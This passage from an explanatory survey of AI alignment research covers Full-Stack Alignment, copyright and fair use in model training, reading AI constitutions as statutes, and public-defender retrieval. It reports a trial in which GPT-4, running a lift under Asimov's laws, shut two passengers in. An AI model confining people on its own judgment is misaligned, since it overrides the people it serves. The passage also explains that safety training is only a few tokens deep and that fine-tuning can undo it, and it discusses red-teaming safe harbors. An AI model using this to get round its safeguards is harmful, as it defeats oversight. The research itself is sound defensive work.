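*Full-Stack Alignment* extends the argument to companies, markets and governments. Edelman, Lowe and their colleagues point out that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm people if the operator has bad incentives. Suppose someone joins a social network to find meaningful friendships. The recommendation system reduces that wish to clicks, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. All three numbers might rise while the person becomes lonelier. The authors want to align AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time.

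They think preferences are a poor basis for this because a choice reveals little about the reasons for it. A person may keep scrolling out of interest, habit or addiction, and the data look the same. A ranking also doesn't help two groups that disagree about free speech, because it records which side each group is on but not the arguments that might change their minds. Economists have tried to correct for choices people make when misinformed or addicted. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to correct already requires a view of what is good for people.

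They also criticise principles in plain text, such as those in an AI constitution. For example, a student might ask for the answers to a take-home exam from a chatbot instructed to be helpful. The chatbot could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems, and "helpful" fits all three. If "be safe" is added after some other mishap, it is hard to predict how the two instructions will interact. They see law as better equipped because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation, and Henderson has explored using legal methods on AI constitutions.

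Their alternative is *thick models of value*. Philosophers call a word like "cruel" thick because it both describes and condemns an act, while "bad" does little more than condemn. A thick model sets rules for what can count as a value and how values relate to one another. It might require, for example, that a value be part of living well, or that a new value correct some mistake in an old one. The moral graph is their main example. They also imagine an assistant that asks what a user means by "health" before trying to improve it. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* describes gyms that are paid for keeping their members lively instead of for selling memberships.

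Very little of this exists. In a table comparing the three approaches, Edelman and colleagues list "Still mostly theoretical" and "Few existing implementations" among the problems with their own approach.

They say that their rules govern only the form of values, much as grammar governs the form of sentences but not their content. This is not entirely convincing, because one of their examples would exclude "acquiring wealth" as only a means to something else, and some people would disagree. Value cards are also text, so a language model still has to interpret them. A list of things to pay attention to gives it more guidance than "be helpful", but the difference is one of degree.

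Li is sympathetic to thick values but worries about methods that ask the public to supply them. Communities with the time and institutions to hold such discussions could end up with better-aligned AI than those without, which would widen existing inequalities. The moral graph trial took a typical participant 15 minutes, and all the participants were American. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question whether the process can work for larger and more diverse populations.

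Lowe was first author of another version of *Full-Stack Alignment*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop (Lowe, Edelman and colleagues, 2025). He was still affiliated with the Meaning Alignment Institute in December 2025, the latest date for which there is clear evidence of where he works. *Aligning to context*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, lists Lowe among those working on this approach and estimates the total effort at about five full-time researchers.

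## Peter Henderson's work on AI, law and safety

Lowe and his co-authors think law handles vague instructions better than an AI constitution does. Henderson is well placed to test that idea because he trained in both law and computer science. At Amazon he worked on the Alexa voice assistant and on cloud services. According to his biography for the Copyright Society, he also spent time at the California Supreme Court with Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became a co-author. Rouse, who profiled him for Princeton, writes that he represented people serving long sentences for minor crimes. His research team also spent time at the Internal Revenue Service to see how it used machine learning in tax audits. He started his job at Princeton in January 2024.

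Henderson told Rouse that human oversight of an algorithm can fail if the person simply approves every output. His example was a Dutch tax authority that wrongly flagged thousands of people for childcare benefit fraud.

### Copyright and fair use

Most text, images and code online are under copyright from the moment someone creates them, and developers have trained models on a great deal of it without a licence. In the United States they usually defend this as *fair use*, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. Courts weigh four factors:

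- the purpose of the use, especially whether it makes something new out of the original
- the nature of the original, since facts get less protection than fiction
- how much of the original the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the market for the original

In *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), Henderson, Li and colleagues distinguish between training a model and what the model later produces. A company that trains a search engine on copyrighted books has copied all of them, but its users see only search results. Courts have accepted this kind of copying when it was a necessary step towards a new product. Google Books, for example, stores entire books and won its case partly because it shows readers only short extracts. A chatbot is different because its output can compete with the book. Henderson and his colleagues imagine a phone assistant that reads a whole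 Dr. Seuss story aloud. That would probably not be fair use, whereas an assistant that stopped after a few paragraphs would be closer to Google Books.

The team tested how much text from well-known books the models of the time would reproduce. Random extracts seldom led to long copied passages, but several models reproduced the first page or two of a Harry Potter book, and OPT-175B reproduced all of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* by Dr. Seuss. ChatGPT also reproduced the Dr. Seuss story, along with about 1,000 words of the first Harry Potter book. GPT-4 reproduced about 7,000 words of the same Harry Potter book, or three and a half chapters. The longest passages came from hand-written prompts about two very popular books, so the tests show what the models could reproduce, not how often an ordinary user would see such copying. GPT-4 could also handle about twice as much text at a time as ChatGPT,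 which may explain part of the gap.

One remedy is a filter that blocks any output sharing too many words with a known book, but it would miss a lot of copying. A court ruled against *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, a Star Trek version of the Dr. Seuss book, although the two texts scored only 0.04 on a scale of overlap from 0 to 1. Shared words are a poor guide to copying, as Lowe had found they were to the quality of a chatbot's replies. Henderson and colleagues want filters that can recognise a similar story told in different words. They also discuss removing works from the training data, tracing an output to the examples behind it, limiting how much any one example can influence a model, and using human feedback to discourage copying. They suggest that the law could shield companies that use strong measures from some liability, but they do not expect these measures to solve the whole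 problem.

In June 2025, two district judges sided with the companies on the training of language models, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) explains that each decision depended on the evidence in that case. The *Bartz* judge considered Anthropic's library of pirated books separately from the training. Anthropic settled that case for $1.5 billion, and Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026.

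On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on AI training and fair use. The dispute concerned 2,243 headnotes, Westlaw's short summaries of points of law. According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them to build a competitor. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) describes how Ross's tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which are not under copyright. Ross therefore lost because of how it trained the tool, not because of the tool's output. Henderson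 and colleagues had thought that training a search tool was probably fair use, particularly if the tool served a different market, whereas Ross's tool competed with Westlaw.

The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that chatbot makers should be concerned anyway, but he was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The question was still open on 5 November 2026, when Williams (2026) reviewed the cases in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

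### Reading an AI constitution as a statute

Anthropic's original method for training with a constitution has a model criticise and revise its own answers using a principle picked at random. A model then judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and those judgements guide further training. If a principle has several reasonable readings, the model may learn from an inconsistent mixture of them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), which Henderson and Cuéllar co-wrote, draws on the law for ways to reduce this inconsistency.

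In one trial they told GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. Two passengers wanted to go to the lobby during an imaginary lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut them in the lift to keep them safe. When told that some time had passed, it let them out because holding them longer might do more harm than good.

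Legal systems have several ways to handle unclear rules. Judges follow earlier decisions, strike down laws that are too vague, and use canons, rules of thumb for reading statutes. Government agencies turn broad statutes into detailed regulations. Henderson and colleagues tried AI equivalents of canons and of redrafting unclear rules.

They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and asked five other models whether chatbot replies in real conversations obeyed each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. The team then told the models how to read the five rules with the most disagreement, for instance narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose. Across 5,000 conversations, the models generally agreed more with these instructions. For the rule that a reply should "indicate a desire solely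 for humanity's benefit", only a few of the 12 instructions increased agreement.

For the redrafting, a single model played 12 readers, each with a different instruction. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of readers who give each answer. For a yes-or-no question, H is 0 when all 12 readers agree, 0.41 when one dissents and 1 when they split evenly. Another model proposed new wordings. In one version of the experiment, the team repeatedly kept the wording with the least disagreement, and in another they trained that model by RL, rewarding it for agreement among the readers and for staying close to the original text. The table shortens the best wordings and gives each one's average entropy over the 5,000 conversations.

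| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
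| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The torture rule shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cake recipe and gets one. A literal reader could say that the reply breaks the original rule, since a recipe does nothing to oppose torture. Someone who looks to the rule's purpose would say the reply is fine. Both would accept it under the revised rule, because the recipe doesn't promote torture.

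But the revised rule also requires less. If a user praises torture, the chatbot can now change the subject, whereas the original rule required it to object. The first three revisions in the table turn a duty to do something into a ban, which is easier to check but weaker. Seven people compared the wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for these revisions. He and his colleagues acknowledge that agreement among readers does not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. The last two revisions seem hardly clearer than the originals, so the readers may have settled on the same answer for most conversations, whether or not it was right. All 12 readers were the same model, and the team did not train a chatbot on the new rules to see whether it behaved more consistently.

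### Safety training and the first few words

Even a clear rule has little value if training changes a model's behaviour only superficially. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply. Henderson and his Princeton colleague Prateek Mittal were the senior authors, and the team presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2025.

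They studied small models from two families, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, using 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained Llama model began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then supplied the opening words of a refusal to the versions without safety training. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model that has only learned to continue text will usually complete a refusal once it has been started, so safety training can achieve a good score just by changing how replies begin.

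To check whether it does so in practice, the team compared each model's predictions before and after safety training, one token at a time, along the text of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

In this formula, p is the probability of a token after safety training and q is the probability before. If training raises the chance of a refusing first word from 10% to 90%, and we treat all other words as one, D is about 1.76. If it raises the chance of a later word from 45% to 50%, D is only about 0.005. In both families, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. So if a reply opens without a refusal, the safety training has little effect on what follows.

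Qi and colleagues think the cause lies in the training data, because people who write model answers do not normally start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never trained to recover from one. The same weakness helps explain why further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can undo safety training. In the researchers' tests, harmful fine-tuning changed the first few tokens most.

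They proposed two fixes. The first adds training examples in which a reply starts badly and then turns into a refusal. This extended the effect of safety training deeper into the reply and often made the model more resistant to common kinds of misuse. The second limits how much later fine-tuning can change the probabilities of the first few tokens, which reduced the loss of safety. It works only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses it. A company can require that for a model on its own servers, but not for one that people can download.

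Later researchers have confirmed the problem and developed further repairs. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activations at the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn, placed partway through a reply. It reports that these activations distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as the reply went on, which suggests that the information needed for a late refusal is often there but unused. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages reduced the probability of unsafe text about three times as much as standard direct preference optimisation did, on average across three models, and still 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens.

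### Protection for outside testers

Qi and colleagues could examine Llama and Gemma in detail because anyone can download them. To test a closed model, researchers need an account, which the company can suspend. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues write that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator copied existing work. Henderson was the last of the paper's 23 authors. Much of their evidence comes from informal conversations with colleagues, and they admit that it leaves out people who were too worried to start such research.

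They ask companies for two promises. Under a *legal safe harbor*, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith, including under US laws on hacking and bypassing copyright protections. Under a *technical safe harbor*, it would not suspend their accounts, or would at least give them a fair appeal. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect other people's data and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. The promises would not protect researchers from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

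A malicious user can claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for them. That would give a company less reason to favour friendly critics, provided the company did not also choose the trusted bodies.

OpenAI extended its existing protection to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft. Cohere, which Pineau joined the following year, allowed stress tests of its models but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over what counts as good faith, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a summary by some of the authors. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.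 In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to look for flaws, but about a year later the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had done so.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard set of protections for good-faith AI testing. CyberScoop traces these protections to HackerOne's earlier work on software security and to a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, so the 2024 proposal may not have been a direct influence. Like that proposal, they protect researchers only where companies adopt them.

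### A search tool for public defenders

Henderson has continued to work inside public agencies since moving to Princeton. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that he and his group built with the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. The office first tried NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions using documents the user supplies. Experienced defenders gave it 100 questions, and 66% of the answers had problems, such as invented citations or a failure to account for the legal context.

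The team therefore built a search engine that finds relevant passages in the office's own past work and leaves the legal argument to the lawyer. It covers 2,896 appeal briefs from the past 25 years, along with internal documents and public directives. A language model adds a short summary of each brief, but only to help defenders decide whether to open it. Defenders entered 194 searches over three rounds of testing. Of the passages they rated, they marked 66% as relevant. A lawyer can skip an irrelevant passage more easily than spot a convincing citation to a case that doesn't exist.

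The briefs are confidential, so the researchers also released a public test with 170 of the defenders' searches and 543 relevant passages from public documents. They scored search models by the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top five results. The best model tested without further training scored 37.1%. Fine-tuning on existing legal datasets, including one based on bar exam questions, made models worse at the defenders' searches. Training on realistic artificial searches helped, as did having a language model work through the legal issue before searching. With both, one small model rose from 27.4% to 36.3%, nearly matching a much larger one. The team repeated each fine-tuning experiment with five random seeds and reported the uncertainty, much as Henderson had urged RL researchers to do when he was at McGill.

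The tool still makes mistakes that matter to a defence lawyer. "Reverse 404(b)" evidence concerns another person's past acts and can help clear a defendant, but a search for it returned only material on the ordinary rule, which prosecutors use against defendants. Keyword searches, which many lawyers are used to, were unhelpful 38% of the time. The public test is also limited, because the researchers chose the relevant passages themselves and an independent reviewer agreed with them only moderately. Stammbach and colleagues measured how well the tool finds passages, but not whether it saves defenders time or helps their clients.
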